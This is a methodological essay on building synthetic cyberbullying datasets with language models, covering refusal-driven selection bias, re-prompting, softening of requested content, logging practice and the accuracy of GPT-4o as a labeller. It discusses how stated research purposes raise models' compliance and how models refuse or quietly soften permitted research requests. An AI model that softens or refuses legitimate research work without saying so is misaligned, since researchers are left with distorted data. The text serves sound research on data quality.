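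A simple average of these ratings could still mislead. In a hypothetical example, a model given no stated purpose accepts every mild request and refuses every severe one, and 20% of the messages in its mild conversations are harmful. With a research framing, it also accepts the severe requests, and 40% of the messages in those conversations are harmful. With equal numbers of each, the average rises from 20% to 30%, even though the model writes mild conversations the same way as before. The fairest comparison would therefore use scenarios that a model almost always accepts under every framing. Differences in the text would then reflect the framing's effect on the writing, and refusal rates for the harder scenarios would show its effect on compliance.

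### Accepting a claim or checking it

Even if a research framing makes models more willing to comply, developers still have to decide whether it should. The main argument for accepting an unverified purpose is that refusals mostly hinder honest people. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can use tools without safeguards, while defenders who rely on safety-trained models lose time. Refusals would similarly hinder bullying researchers more than bullies, who can write insults without help or run open models such as Llama 3.3 on their own machines. A conversation between invented pupils also has no real target.

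The main argument against giving weight to a stated research purpose is that anyone can claim one. *WildGuard* (2024), which describes a tool for detecting harmful requests and refusals, includes an example in its guidelines for annotators. A user claims to be supporting research on hate speech detection but asks for abusive emails for a friend to send to real people. The guidelines class the request as harmful despite the claim. A stated purpose should carry little weight when the rest of the request contradicts it.

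Public opinion offers little support for rules that depend heavily on the user's intent. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that intent explained only 0.04% of the variation in people's views of what the model should do, while the way the model responded explained about 22%. But the participants were reacting to particular replies, and they might have given intent more weight if asked to design a policy.

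Verified access would replace the claim that the task is research with evidence that is harder to fake. Campbell and colleagues note that authorisation in real security work is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role, and they argue that models should be able to take it into account. For bullying research, a university team might show a provider its ethics approval and receive an account that permits fictional harassment and keeps logs the provider can inspect. Few people planning misuse could produce the same evidence, so it would stay informative even if everyone knew about the scheme.

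Verifying researchers' identities would delay research and could exclude students, small charities and independent researchers. It also wouldn't show what someone will do with the text. And verification might only solve the problem of refusal, because the bullies in the generated conversations could still be too polite unless the provider also offered verified researchers a model that softens its writing less.

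An unverified research purpose seems sufficient for a small batch of conversations about invented pupils, mainly because there is no real victim. Writing abuse about an identifiable child should not be acceptable even if the user's account is verified. Verification is easier to justify for access to models with fewer safeguards or for large-scale generation, but it would achieve little if anyone could download the results. Kazemi and colleagues offered the data from *Synthetic vs. Gold* on request for research. *SynBullying* is publicly available, although Kazemi and colleagues write in the same paper that access should be limited to researchers and practitioners.

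## How repeating a refused prompt can bias the data

To collect 40 conversations from each model for *SynBullying*, Kazemi and colleagues re-sent any prompt that a model refused, so the dataset reached its planned size however often the models refused. They describe the refusals as occasional, but neither the October 2025 version of their paper nor the March 2026 version gives a number, and the appendix with the full prompts doesn't either. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, also by Kazemi and colleagues, describes the same procedure without counts. Readers can't tell whether GPT-4o refused once or thirty times, or whether it refused the ballet scenario more often than the homework one.

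The missing number matters because re-prompting can cause selection bias, which arises when the properties researchers want to study affect what enters the dataset. If a model tends to refuse when a conversation would turn out severe, the collected conversations will be too mild, and repeating the prompt won't recover the severe ones.

### Refusal as a sampling problem

Suppose that each time the model receives the prompt, it has a possible conversation *y* in prospect. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of that conversation and *a*(*y*) the probability that the model delivers it instead of refusing. The conversations in the dataset then follow the distribution

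P(*y* | accepted) = *p*(*y*) *a*(*y*) / Σ *p*(*z*) *a*(*z*),

where the sum runs over all possible conversations *z* and equals the overall acceptance rate.

In a hypothetical example, 60% of the drafts are mild and 40% are severe. The model refuses 5% of the mild ones and 60% of the severe ones.

| Draft | Share of drafts | Refusal rate | Accepted per 100 calls | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
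| Mild | 60% | 5% | 57 | 78% |
| Severe | 40% | 60% | 16 | 22% |
| All | 100% | 27% | 73 | 100% |

A researcher who wants 40 conversations needs about 55 calls (40 divided by 0.73). About nine of the 40 will be severe, compared with 16 in an unfiltered sample. A dataset of 4,000 conversations collected this way would still be about 22% severe.

Suppose instead that the model refuses 27% of the time regardless of what it would have written. The acceptance probability is then 0.73 for every draft, so it cancels out of the formula, and repeating the prompt leaves the severe share of the dataset at the correct 40%. The researcher still makes about 55 calls and gets about 15 refusals, as in the first case, so we can't tell from the number of refusals alone whether the dataset is biased.

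### When refusals depend on the text

The idea of a draft is a simplification, because a language model does not compose the conversation before it replies. If it refuses in its first sentence, it has written none of the quarrel. The requests for ballet conversations were also identical, so only chance determined which ones a model refused. The accepted conversations are therefore a sample of what the model writes once it starts a conversation, and re-prompting adds no further bias.

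If the model can stop partway, the text it has already written can affect whether it finishes the conversation. Suppose it has written 60 messages when the bullies turn to threats, and it breaks off with an apology. The researcher discards the fragment and sends the prompt again. Conversations that stay calm are more likely to reach the end, so they are overrepresented in the dataset. A separate filter that checks the model's text has the same effect by design. Google offers one for its Gemini models, and *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* tested Gemini 1.5 Pro both without the filter and with it set to block only text that was very likely to be unsafe. A model that reasons before it answers might also plan the conversation and then refuse to write it.

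GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2 reply without a separate reasoning stage, so many of their refusals probably came at the start. If so, *SynBullying* is closer to the harmless case than to the 22% example. But Kazemi and colleagues don't report when the models refused, and a few abandoned conversations among 40 could make a visible difference.

### What scenario quotas correct

Even if refusals don't depend on the text the model would have written, they may depend on the scenario. Without quotas, a scenario that a model often refuses would have fewer conversations. The quotas in *SynBullying* prevent this by fixing each scenario's share, but selection by *a*(*y*) still occurs within each scenario.

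Suppose that half of the ballet conversations a model might write contain homophobic insults, and a filter blocks 80% of these and 20% of the others. The researcher needs about 32 calls to obtain 16 ballet conversations, and only about three of them will contain such insults instead of eight. A reader who checks the totals won't notice this bias because the dataset has the planned number of ballet conversations.

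A quota for homophobic conversations would correct their number, but the researcher would have to specify in the prompt which conversations should contain homophobic insults. The model could still refuse the crudest of these most often, which would leave a similar bias within the quota. Quotas can only correct for properties that the researcher chose in advance or can identify in the finished text.

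### How refusals vary between runs, topics and groups

Re-prompting works only if a model sometimes accepts a request that it has refused before. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. On average, 24.9% of the requests received more than one label. Some of these switched only between partial and full help, but 17.8% of the requests were refused on some runs and at least partly fulfilled on others.

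Replies varied less at low temperatures. At temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, the label changed across five runs for 7.8% of the requests, compared with 19.4% at the highest temperature tested. Some of the changes at zero were errors by the labelling model. For one of the four models, at least 9 of 81 changes occurred even though all five replies were identical. Automatic refusal counts are likely to contain similar noise.

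The topic of a request affected the stability of the replies more than the temperature did. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. He suggests that models' replies vary where the boundary of harm is unclear. A quarrel between invented pupils may well be such a case, since it contains abuse but has no real victim. Requests with several sentences also tended to be less stable, and the *SynBullying* prompt is a long paragraph. But the correlation was weak, and Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, whereas Llama 3.3 has 70 billion.

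Refusals also depend on who the target is. The study of selective refusal inserted each of 41 groups into 800 templates for toxic requests, which gave 32,800 prompts. Prompts from the same template differed only in the group named. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim and least often when it was Taoist. Requests about Mexicans were refused more often than requests about Americans, Canadians or the French. Llama and Gemini also refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about other men and women, while GPT-4o's refusals did not differ significantly by gender.

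If researchers asked for bullying conversations about many kinds of victim and kept whatever they received, this pattern could leave them with the fewest examples for some of the pupils most exposed to prejudice. Separate quotas for religion and gender would not fully solve the problem, because *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* found that adding a transgender identity to a religion or nationality often raised the refusal rate well above the rate for that religion or nationality alone. That study tested open requests for stereotypes and insults, however, and nobody has shown that the same differences appear when a model writes a fictional class chat.

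If every request in a project is different, the number of attempts allowed also affects which topics the dataset covers. Suppose that a team gives up on a request after five refusals and that each attempt is independent. A request that the model refuses half the time has a 97% chance of entering the dataset, while one that it refuses 95% of the time has a 23% chance.

### What a refusal count would establish

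Researchers can't inspect a conversation that a model refused to write, but they can calculate how much difference the refused conversations could have made. Let *r* be the share of calls that the model refused and *s* the share of accepted conversations that are severe. The severe share *S* of all the conversations, including the refused ones, must satisfy

*s*(1 − *r*) ≤ *S* ≤ *s*(1 − *r*) + *r*.

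The lower bound assumes that every refused conversation would have been mild, and the upper bound that every one would have been severe. If the model refused 10% of the calls and 40% of the accepted conversations are severe, the severe share with refused conversations included lies between 36% and 46%. The gap between the bounds equals the refusal rate, so a team that logs its refusals can calculate both bounds without knowing why the model refused. Without a log, the upper bound could be as high as 100%.

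In a small dataset, chance matters more than a few refusals. If 40% of 40 conversations are severe, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, while the bounds for a 10% refusal rate are only ten points apart. With 4,000 conversations, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.5 points, but the width of the bounds doesn't change. Selection bias therefore becomes the larger concern as researchers generate more data.

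Refusals can explain only part of why GPT-4o's conversations are so mild. An automatic classifier flagged 1.95% of its messages as toxic, compared with 19.21% of the pupils' messages and 39.8% of Grok's. Suppose the conversations GPT-4o refused to write would have been as toxic as Grok's and as long as the ones it wrote. For refusals to explain the whole gap between GPT-4o and the pupils, GPT-4o would need to have refused about 46% of the calls, or roughly 34 refusals for 40 completed conversations. Kazemi and colleagues called the refusals occasional, so there were probably far fewer. Most of the difference must come from how GPT-4o wrote the conversations it accepted.

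### Softening and safe partial answers

Sending the prompt again can't fix softening. When a model softens a conversation, it already accepts the prompt with high probability, so the problem lies in *p*(*y*), the distribution of what it writes, and each new call draws from that same distribution. If 2% of a model's conversations are as harsh as a real quarrel, a thousand more will include about 20 harsh ones and 980 that are too mild. Researchers could keep only the harsh ones, but the severity of the dataset would then depend on their cutoff and would no longer be evidence of how the model portrays bullying.

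Softening also makes a refusal count less informative, because a model can avoid writing bullying without refusing. Human judges found no recognisable bullying in a third of the GPT-4o snippets they read, although every snippet came from an accepted conversation.

Newer training methods may make this more common. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as much as it safely can, whereas earlier models learned to either comply or refuse. The training penalizes unsafe text in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help. In a comparison with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, this training shifted replies from outright refusals towards safe alternatives and partial answers.

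In the hypothetical model above, such training could replace every refusal with a mild conversation, so the researcher would need only 40 calls for 40 conversations. Of every 100 drafts, 16 would still be severe and 84 would now be mild. The severe share of the dataset would fall from 22% to 16%, making the dataset more distorted than before. With no refusals in the log, the researcher would have less evidence of the distortion, and the bounds would wrongly imply that 16% was the exact answer.

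It is uncertain how far this applies to bullying. Safe partial answers suit requests for information, where a model can explain a subject in general and leave out dangerous details. A class chat has no such details, and a model that leaves out the insults has not written what the researcher asked for. Models also still refuse openly, as Becker and colleagues found with GPT-5-nano.

A model may also soften the conversations it writes inconsistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested how models adjust their help when the apparent intent of a request changes but the task stays the same. Some models switched to a different kind of response after a minor change in wording. Others failed to recognise that a request called for a limited answer, or failed to keep to the limits as they wrote. A bullying dataset from such a model could mix harsh and softened conversations for reasons unrelated to the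 scenarios.

Researchers can detect softening only by comparing the text with what they asked for. For example, they can specify the severity of each conversation in the prompt and have people who don't know the instruction rate its severity. If the conversations requested as severe receive similar ratings to those requested as mild, the model has softened them. Specifying severity also lets researchers calculate a separate refusal rate for each level.

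### The 16 missing conversations in BullyBench

BullyBench reports more about its failures than *SynBullying* does. Verma and colleagues report 134 completed conversations from 150 runs of Llama 3.3 (89.33%), and their appendix breaks this down by vignette. Of the 15 vignettes, three have all ten conversations, nine are missing one, two are missing two, and one is missing three.

The appendix doesn't explain why the 16 runs failed. Llama may have refused, but the prompt also required exactly 50 messages in a strict format, each with a number, username and role. A model can easily produce the wrong number of messages or drop the format partway through, and the researchers may have excluded such conversations. We therefore can't treat 10.67% as Llama's refusal rate.

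The breakdown allows a rough test of whether the failures depended on the type of incident. If every run had the same chance of failing, we would expect about five vignettes to be complete, six to lack one conversation and four to lack more. The actual numbers are three, nine and three, so the failures are no more concentrated in particular vignettes than we would expect by chance. But with only ten runs per vignette, this test could detect only large differences. It also can't show whether the harshest conversations within each vignette were more likely to fail.

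The bounds still apply, whatever caused the failures. Since 10.67% of the runs are missing, any percentage of conversations calculated from the remaining 134 is uncertain by about that much. The mix of incidents has changed only a little. The vignette with seven conversations makes up 5.2% of the dataset and each complete vignette makes up 7.5%, compared with 6.7% for each if no run had failed.

### Other ways to handle a refusal

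Instead of resending a refused prompt, researchers can leave the item out, reword the request, use a different model or have a person write the text. Each choice affects the data differently.

If all the requests are identical, leaving out refused items gives conversations with the same distribution as re-prompting, but fewer of them. If the requests differ, leaving items out is worse in one respect, because the requests that a model refuses most often lose the most conversations. Its advantage is that readers can see the gaps. BullyBench, for example, has 134 of 150 planned conversations, so a reader can ask what happened to the rest.

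Rewording a prompt changes what the model writes, not only whether it responds. A request that the model accepts more readily may also be milder, so if researchers reword only the refused prompts, the most severe scenarios receive the mildest instructions, and the differences in severity between scenarios shrink. *OpenSafeIntent* found sensitivity to small changes in wording, which makes the size of this effect hard to predict. Researchers can avoid the problem by regenerating the whole dataset with the new wording.

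Changing the model can introduce a much larger difference. In *ToxiLab*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2025) prompted several older open models to generate political and hateful text for training content filters. Mistral 7B produced valid samples at least 85% of the time for both kinds. Llama 2 13B did equally well on political text but managed at most 10% on hate speech. If a team used Llama by default and switched to Mistral whenever Llama failed, most of its political text would come from Llama and nearly all of its hate speech from Mistral. A detector trained on this data could appear to recognise hate speech when it had actually learned to recognise Mistral's style.

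Replacing even a few refused conversations with another model's can bias the data. Suppose that GPT-4o refuses 4 of 40 bullying conversations and a researcher fills the gaps with conversations by Grok. If all 40 are the same length and each model produces toxic messages at the same rate as in *SynBullying*, about 5.7% of the messages will be toxic, and the four replacements will contain more than two-thirds of those. It would be better to have both models attempt every item and to analyse their conversations separately, as Kazemi and colleagues did.

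Human rewriting is the only one of these methods that can add the missing severe conversations, because a person can write what a model refused or softened. But the rewritten conversations reflect the writer's own idea of how teenagers bully one another, and a detector may again learn to distinguish human writing from model writing. Writing abuse can also distress the writer, and avoiding that distress is one of the main reasons for using a language model.

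People also decline to write some things. The teenagers who helped with BullyBench could skip any task that involved cyberbullying. Verma and colleagues had them write only from a bystander's perspective to lower the risk of reviving painful experiences, and acknowledge that this restriction may leave out real confrontations. Of the 553 messages in the resulting set, 97 are by bullies and only 25 by victims. The selection formula applies to these writers as well as to models, although people can explain what they left out and why.

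When conversations come from a single fixed prompt, repeating the prompt after a refusal is reasonable as long as the researchers count the refusals. Rewording the prompt or changing the model is harder to justify when it affects only some of the items. Human writing is most useful as a separate comparison set, which is how BullyBench uses it.

### What to log

A useful log has an entry for every call, including those that produced nothing usable. Each entry should contain:

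- the exact prompt, with the scenario, the type of victim and any requested severity
- the model's version, the temperature, the date and the settings of any safety filter
- the complete reply, even if it is a refusal or an unfinished conversation
- the type of outcome: an immediate refusal, a refusal partway through, a block by a filter, a formatting error, a conversation with a disclaimer, or a complete conversation
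- the number of earlier attempts at the same item, and the limit on attempts
- any later change of wording, model or author

Researchers should also report how they identified refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* first searched for common refusal phrases and then had a language model sort the remaining replies into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. Two annotators checked 500 samples, and the automatic labels had a weighted F1 score of about 92% against theirs. Errors at this level matter little if a model refuses half of its requests, but they could outnumber the true refusals if it refuses only 5%. In a project with a few hundred calls, a person can read every short or unfinished reply.

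The full log does not have to be published, since unfinished conversations may contain abuse. A table of outcomes by model and scenario would be enough for most readers. For *SynBullying*, the table would have 12 rows, one for each combination of three models and four scenarios.

Other researchers could reconstruct part of that table. Llama 3.3 is an open model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the four prompts many times and count the refusals. GPT-4o runs only on servers that OpenAI controls, so once the company withdraws the February 2025 version, nobody outside it can measure how often that version refused.

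## How the generated messages are labelled as harmful or harmless

The 120 conversations in *SynBullying* contain 12,030 messages. Each message is coded with its writer's role, but the role doesn't show whether the message is harmful, since a bully can write something harmless and a defender can answer with an insult. Kazemi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o label every message, using the September 2025 version, which is seven months newer than the version that generated a third of the conversations. They compared its labels with human ones only on the pupils' role-play, so nobody has measured the labels' accuracy on the generated messages.

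### Labelling whole conversations or single messages

GPT-4o receives one complete conversation per request, with the text of each message and the role of its sender. Its instructions are to read the whole conversation, mark each message as harmful or harmless, and give every harmful message at least one type. The twelve types include threats, several kinds of insult, exclusion, defamation and encouragement of harassment, and each comes with a short definition and examples. A message can have several types, and harmful messages from the victim are also labelled as harmful.

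In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, by contrast, Kazemi and colleagues had the models label each message without seeing the earlier ones. A labeller who sees only the message "Can't wait to hear you on Friday!" is unlikely to recognise it as mockery. GPT-4o still agreed with the human labels on 83.1% of the 439 test messages. The later method, which used whole conversations, reached 83.3% agreement on all 2,192 messages of the role-play.

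This doesn't prove that context is useless, because the two tests used different messages and different versions of GPT-4o, and only the single-message prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Most messages may also be easy to judge alone, in which case an average would hide any improvement on the few that aren't. A better test would give one model the same messages with and without their context, and have people review those whose labels change.

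The role codes may also influence the labels. GPT-4o may label an ambiguous message harmful only because the code identifies its writer as a bully. The label will sometimes be correct, but a finding that bullies write more harmful messages than defenders would then be partly circular. Researchers could check for this by removing or swapping the codes and labelling the conversations again.

### Agreement with human labels

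The human labels come from *Creating a WhatsApp Dataset to Study Pre-teen Cyberbullying* (Sprugnoli, Menini and colleagues, 2018). Two linguists marked expressions within the Italian messages, so one message could have separate labels for a general insult and a remark about someone's weight. They marked 1,203 expressions, of which 381 defended the victim. The researchers measured agreement on one chat, where the linguists' labels for the type of expression matched 87% of the time.

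Kazemi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the human ones, reduced to harmful and harmless:

| | GPT-4o: harmless | GPT-4o: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmless | 1,279 | 249 | 1,528 |
| People: harmful | 116 | 548 | 664 |
| Total | 1,395 | 797 | 2,192 |

GPT-4o's labels matched people's labels for 82.5% of the messages that people considered harmful (sensitivity) and 83.7% of those they considered harmless (specificity). Harmless messages are more than twice as common as harmful ones, so similar error rates produce many more false alarms than misses. Of the messages that GPT-4o labelled harmful, people had labelled 31% harmless.

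These figures may be slightly too favourable. Kazemi and colleagues refined their prompts on a development set, which in *Synthetic vs. Gold* came from the role-play. If they did the same for *SynBullying*, the test includes messages they used to improve the prompt.

The overall agreement of 83.3% also sounds better than it is, because a program that called every message harmless would agree with people 69.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

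κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both labellers kept their overall shares of harmful labels but assigned them independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here people called 30.3% of the messages harmful and GPT-4o called 36.4% harmful. By chance, they would both choose "harmful" for 11.0% of messages and "harmless" for 44.4%, which makes *p*ₑ about 0.554. Kappa is then (0.8335 − 0.5538) / (1 − 0.5538) = 0.627.

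Kazemi and colleagues compare this with a kappa of 0.69 between people and conclude that GPT-4o comes close to human reliability. But the human figure comes from different material. Van Hee, Lefever and colleagues (2015), in *Detection and Fine-Grained Classification of Cyberbullying Events*, measured it on about 6,500 Dutch posts from ASK.fm, in a corpus where only about one post in 15 involved bullying. Kappa depends on how common the harmful class is, so GPT-4o would score only about 0.33 at that proportion, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

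A closer, though small, human comparison comes from a teenager and two experts on bullying, who later judged the 130 translated messages about homework. Their kappas with a harmful/harmless version of the original labels were 0.57, 0.69 and 0.73. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.627 on the full set falls within this range, so it seems to agree with the linguists about as well as other people do.

### Reliability by type of bullying

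GPT-4o is much less consistent at naming the type of harm. For six types, the table gives its F1 score, the number of expressions that the Italian linguists marked and, where Van Hee and colleagues measured it, the kappa between human annotators on the Dutch posts.

| Type | GPT-4o's F1 (%) | Kappa between people | Expressions in the role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on relatives | 71 | – | 28 |
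| Body shaming | 66 | – | 45 |
| Threats or blackmail | 63 | 0.52 | 81 |
| Curses or exclusion | 61 | 0.19 | 200 |
| Encouraging harassment | 48 | 0.21 | 63 |
| Defamation | 11 | 0 | 23 |

A labeller can usually recognise an insult to someone's mother from the words. Defamation means revealing embarrassing or damaging information about the victim to an audience, so the labeller may also need to know whether the information was private and who is reading.

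Kazemi and colleagues attribute the low score for defamation to the difficulty of the category rather than a weakness of the model, since people did not agree on it beyond chance either. But defamation appeared in about one in 527 of the Dutch posts, so a sample of 6,500 would contain only about a dozen cases. The category may well be hard, but a kappa for human agreement based on so few cases can't show that GPT-4o did as well as possible.

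GPT-4o also used the defamation label far more often than the linguists did. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi and colleagues report that defamation makes up 10.79% of the harmful messages in the authentic dataset, or 86 of the 797 messages GPT-4o labelled harmful, while the linguists marked only 23 expressions as defamation. Given these counts, an F1 of 11% means that GPT-4o and the linguists agreed on only about six messages. The published distribution of bullying types in the pupils' role-play therefore reflects GPT-4o's labels too, and its figure for defamation is unreliable.

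### Correcting the harmful shares

The main comparison of harmful messages also uses GPT-4o's labels for the authentic dataset in place of the human ones. Kazemi and colleagues describe this dataset as manually labelled by experts, but the harmful share they report, 36.36%, is based on GPT-4o's count of 797 out of 2,192. The share is 30.3% under the human labels.

Using one labeller for both the pupils' and the models' messages is reasonable, because some of its errors then affect both sets. But readers need to know about it, because someone who compares the human figure of 30.3% with the 34.5% reported for GPT-4o's conversations would conclude that GPT-4o wrote more harmful messages than the pupils. When GPT-4o labels both sets, its own conversations contain slightly fewer harmful messages than the pupils' do.

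A standard formula can correct a share for a labeller's known error rates. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for labels from language models. Let *θ* be the true harmful share, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The share *p* that the model labels harmful consists of correct detections and false alarms:

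*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for *θ*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

For GPT-4o's conversations, this is (0.3453 + 0.8370 − 1) / 0.6623, or about 27.5%. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Who wrote the messages | Labelled harmful by GPT-4o | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
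| Pupils | 36.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38.6% | 33.7% |
| Grok-2 | 53.6% | 56.3% |

The pupils' corrected share necessarily matches the human count, because the error rates come from the same messages. Grok's share rises after correction because more than half of its messages are harmful, which leaves fewer harmless messages to flag wrongly and more harmful ones to miss. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 48% of messages are harmful.

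If every message were independent, the corrected shares for the three models would have margins of error of three to four percentage points. The real margins are wider because messages in the same conversation resemble one another, and because GPT-4o labels them in a single reply, so one misreading of the quarrel could affect many labels. Grok clearly wrote a larger share of harmful messages than the pupils did, but the differences between the pupils and the other two models are too small to interpret.

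### Whether the error rates carry over

The correction assumes that GPT-4o mislabels generated messages at the same rates as the pupils' translated ones. This may not hold, because Grok's and Llama's messages are about twice as long as the pupils', the mix of scenarios differs, and GPT-4o's softened conversations may contain more borderline remarks.

Even a moderate change in specificity would affect the corrected share. If GPT-4o correctly labelled 90% of the harmless messages in its own conversations instead of 83.7%, the corrected share would be 33.8%, which is higher than the pupils' share. If it correctly labelled only 78%, the corrected share would be 20.7%.

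Research on models as judges suggests that their error rates vary with the model that wrote the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two models grade other models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The study scored the judges with Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison of Qwen's and Gemma's accuracy, assuming the same judge error rates for both gave a confident result that favoured the less accurate model.

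GPT-4o's *J* on the role-play is 0.66, so its labels are a much better starting point than Mistral's grades in biology. *J* is the denominator of the correction formula, so errors in the assumed rates change the result more when *J* is low. At 0.66, an error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the corrected share for GPT-4o's conversations by about 1.1 points, while at 0.09 it would change a share of that size by about eight points.

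### When one model writes and labels

GPT-4o's labels for its own conversations may have a further problem, because the writer and the labeller are versions of the same model. Kazemi and colleagues mention self-preference, a tendency of models to favour their own output, as a known problem with using models as judges. Here, the shared origin could bias the labels in either direction. GPT-4o might label a tame remark harmful because it resembles what the model writes for a bully, or label a hurtful remark harmless because training led the model to treat such wording as acceptable.

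The toxicity classifier flagged the pupils' messages about ten times as often as GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o labelled similar shares of both as harmful. GPT-4o may have written many messages that exclude or belittle someone politely, which a toxicity classifier could easily miss. It may also have labelled harmless messages as harmful. The human judges found no bullying in a third of GPT-4o's excerpts, but they rated 20 messages at a time, so their answers can't show which individual labels are wrong.

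Poor labels on a model's own text would not by themselves prove self-preference. In Fiedler's biology test, a newer Gemma model judged Gemma 3's answers less well than Qwen's, with a *J* of 0.18 against 0.53. Mistral, which is unrelated to either model, showed a similar gap, so something about Gemma 3's answers probably made them harder to grade. Testing only the Gemma judge might have suggested that the family connection was the cause.

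The same design would work for bullying. GPT-4o, Llama and Grok could each label all three sets of conversations, and researchers could compare their errors on a sample that people had also labelled. If GPT-4o made unusually many errors on its own messages and the other two did not, self-preference or a shared blind spot could plausibly explain this. The human labels would be needed even where the three models agreed, because all three might misjudge the same messages.

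### Human labels on a generated sample

Kazemi and colleagues' human evaluation used excerpts from 24 generated conversations, two per scenario from each model. At the dataset's average length, those conversations contain about 2,400 messages, slightly more than the whole role-play. Two people could independently label every message without knowing GPT-4o's labels or which model wrote the text. This would show how often GPT-4o mislabels each model's messages and how far people agree on this kind of material.

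They could also correct the harmful shares without borrowing error rates from the pupils' messages. Fiedler describes an estimator called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the automatic ones to adjust for differences between the sample and the full dataset:

*θ* = *h* + *λ*(*p*_all − *p*_sample).

Here *h* is the share of the sample that people label harmful, *p*_sample and *p*_all are the shares that the model labels harmful in the sample and the full dataset, and *λ* is a weight chosen to reduce random error. For example, if people labelled 25% of the sampled GPT-4o messages harmful, and GPT-4o labelled 33% of the sample and 34.5% of all its messages harmful, the estimate with *λ* set to 1 would be 26.5%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed fairly reliable even when the judge's accuracy differed between models.

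People would have to read abusive text to produce these labels, but only for 24 conversations, a fifth of the dataset. GPT-4o could still label the other 96 alone.

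## How the text and behaviour compare with teenagers' role-play

In two papers, Kazemi and colleagues compared the generated conversations with the pupils' role-play. *SynBullying* covers vocabulary, sentiment, swearing and toxicity. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* also covers how people in each role behave and how toxicity changes during a quarrel. GPT-4o's conversations are much milder than the pupils', Grok-2's are harsher, and Llama 3.3's are usually closest in the overall amount of hostility. In all three models' conversations, the characters also behave in a narrower range of ways than the pupils did.

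### Toxic messages and swearing

Kazemi and colleagues measured toxicity with ToxicBERT, a small language model that rates how offensive a message is from 0 to 1. They counted a message as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. By this measure, 19.2% of the pupils' messages are toxic, compared with 1.95% of GPT-4o's, 15.4% of Llama's and 39.8% of Grok's.

Message length complicates the comparison because Grok's and Llama's messages are about twice as long as the pupils' and so have more room for an insult. For every 100 words and punctuation marks, the pupils wrote 2.3 toxic messages, Grok 2.4, Llama 1.0 and GPT-4o 0.2. This rate is a fairer guide to how hostile the writing is, but the share of messages that are toxic matters more to a moderator who reviews them one at a time.

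Message length may also explain some of the sentiment results. Kazemi and colleagues used VADER, a tool that scores a message by its positive and negative words. It rated 45% of the pupils' messages as neutral, but only 34% of GPT-4o's, 18% of Llama's and 15% of Grok's. A three-word reply often contains no emotional word, while a 16-word message usually has one. All three models also wrote a larger share of positive messages than the pupils, including Grok (39% against 30%). Some of these may be sarcastic praise, which VADER would usually rate as positive.

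The two papers' figures for swearing are inconsistent. In *SynBullying*, the pupils used 0.78 swear words per 100 words and punctuation marks, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for Llama and 1.36 for Grok. The later paper defines its rate in the same way, but its figures for the pupils' four roles range from 1.71% to 8.73%. An overall rate can't be lower than the lowest of the role rates, so the papers must use different units.

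The later figures are probably percentages of messages that contain swearing. Weighted by how much each role wrote, they average 5.7% for the pupils and 3.9% for Llama. Converting the earlier rates with the average message lengths gives similar figures of 6.5 and 4.1 swear words per 100 messages. The numbers in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and its blind spot

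Many of the comparisons use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions, with shares *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, and *m*ᵢ is the average of *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ).

The result is zero if the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, if they have nothing in common. (The published divergences for role shares match this formula with natural logarithms. With base 2, the maximum would be 1.)

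To compare toxicity across roles as a distribution, researchers must first convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The pupils' mean toxicity scores are 0.268 for bullies, 0.243 for bully supporters, 0.178 for victim supporters and 0.055 for victims, or 36%, 33%, 24% and 7% of their total. If a model doubled every score, its bullies would average 0.536 and its victims 0.110, but the shares would stay the same and the divergence would be zero.

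Grok comes close to this example. Kazemi and colleagues found that, of the three models, it had the lowest divergence for toxicity across roles (0.0123) but the largest average error in the scores (0.179). The pupils' four scores average 0.186, so if Grok's are higher in every role, they average about 0.365, almost twice as high.

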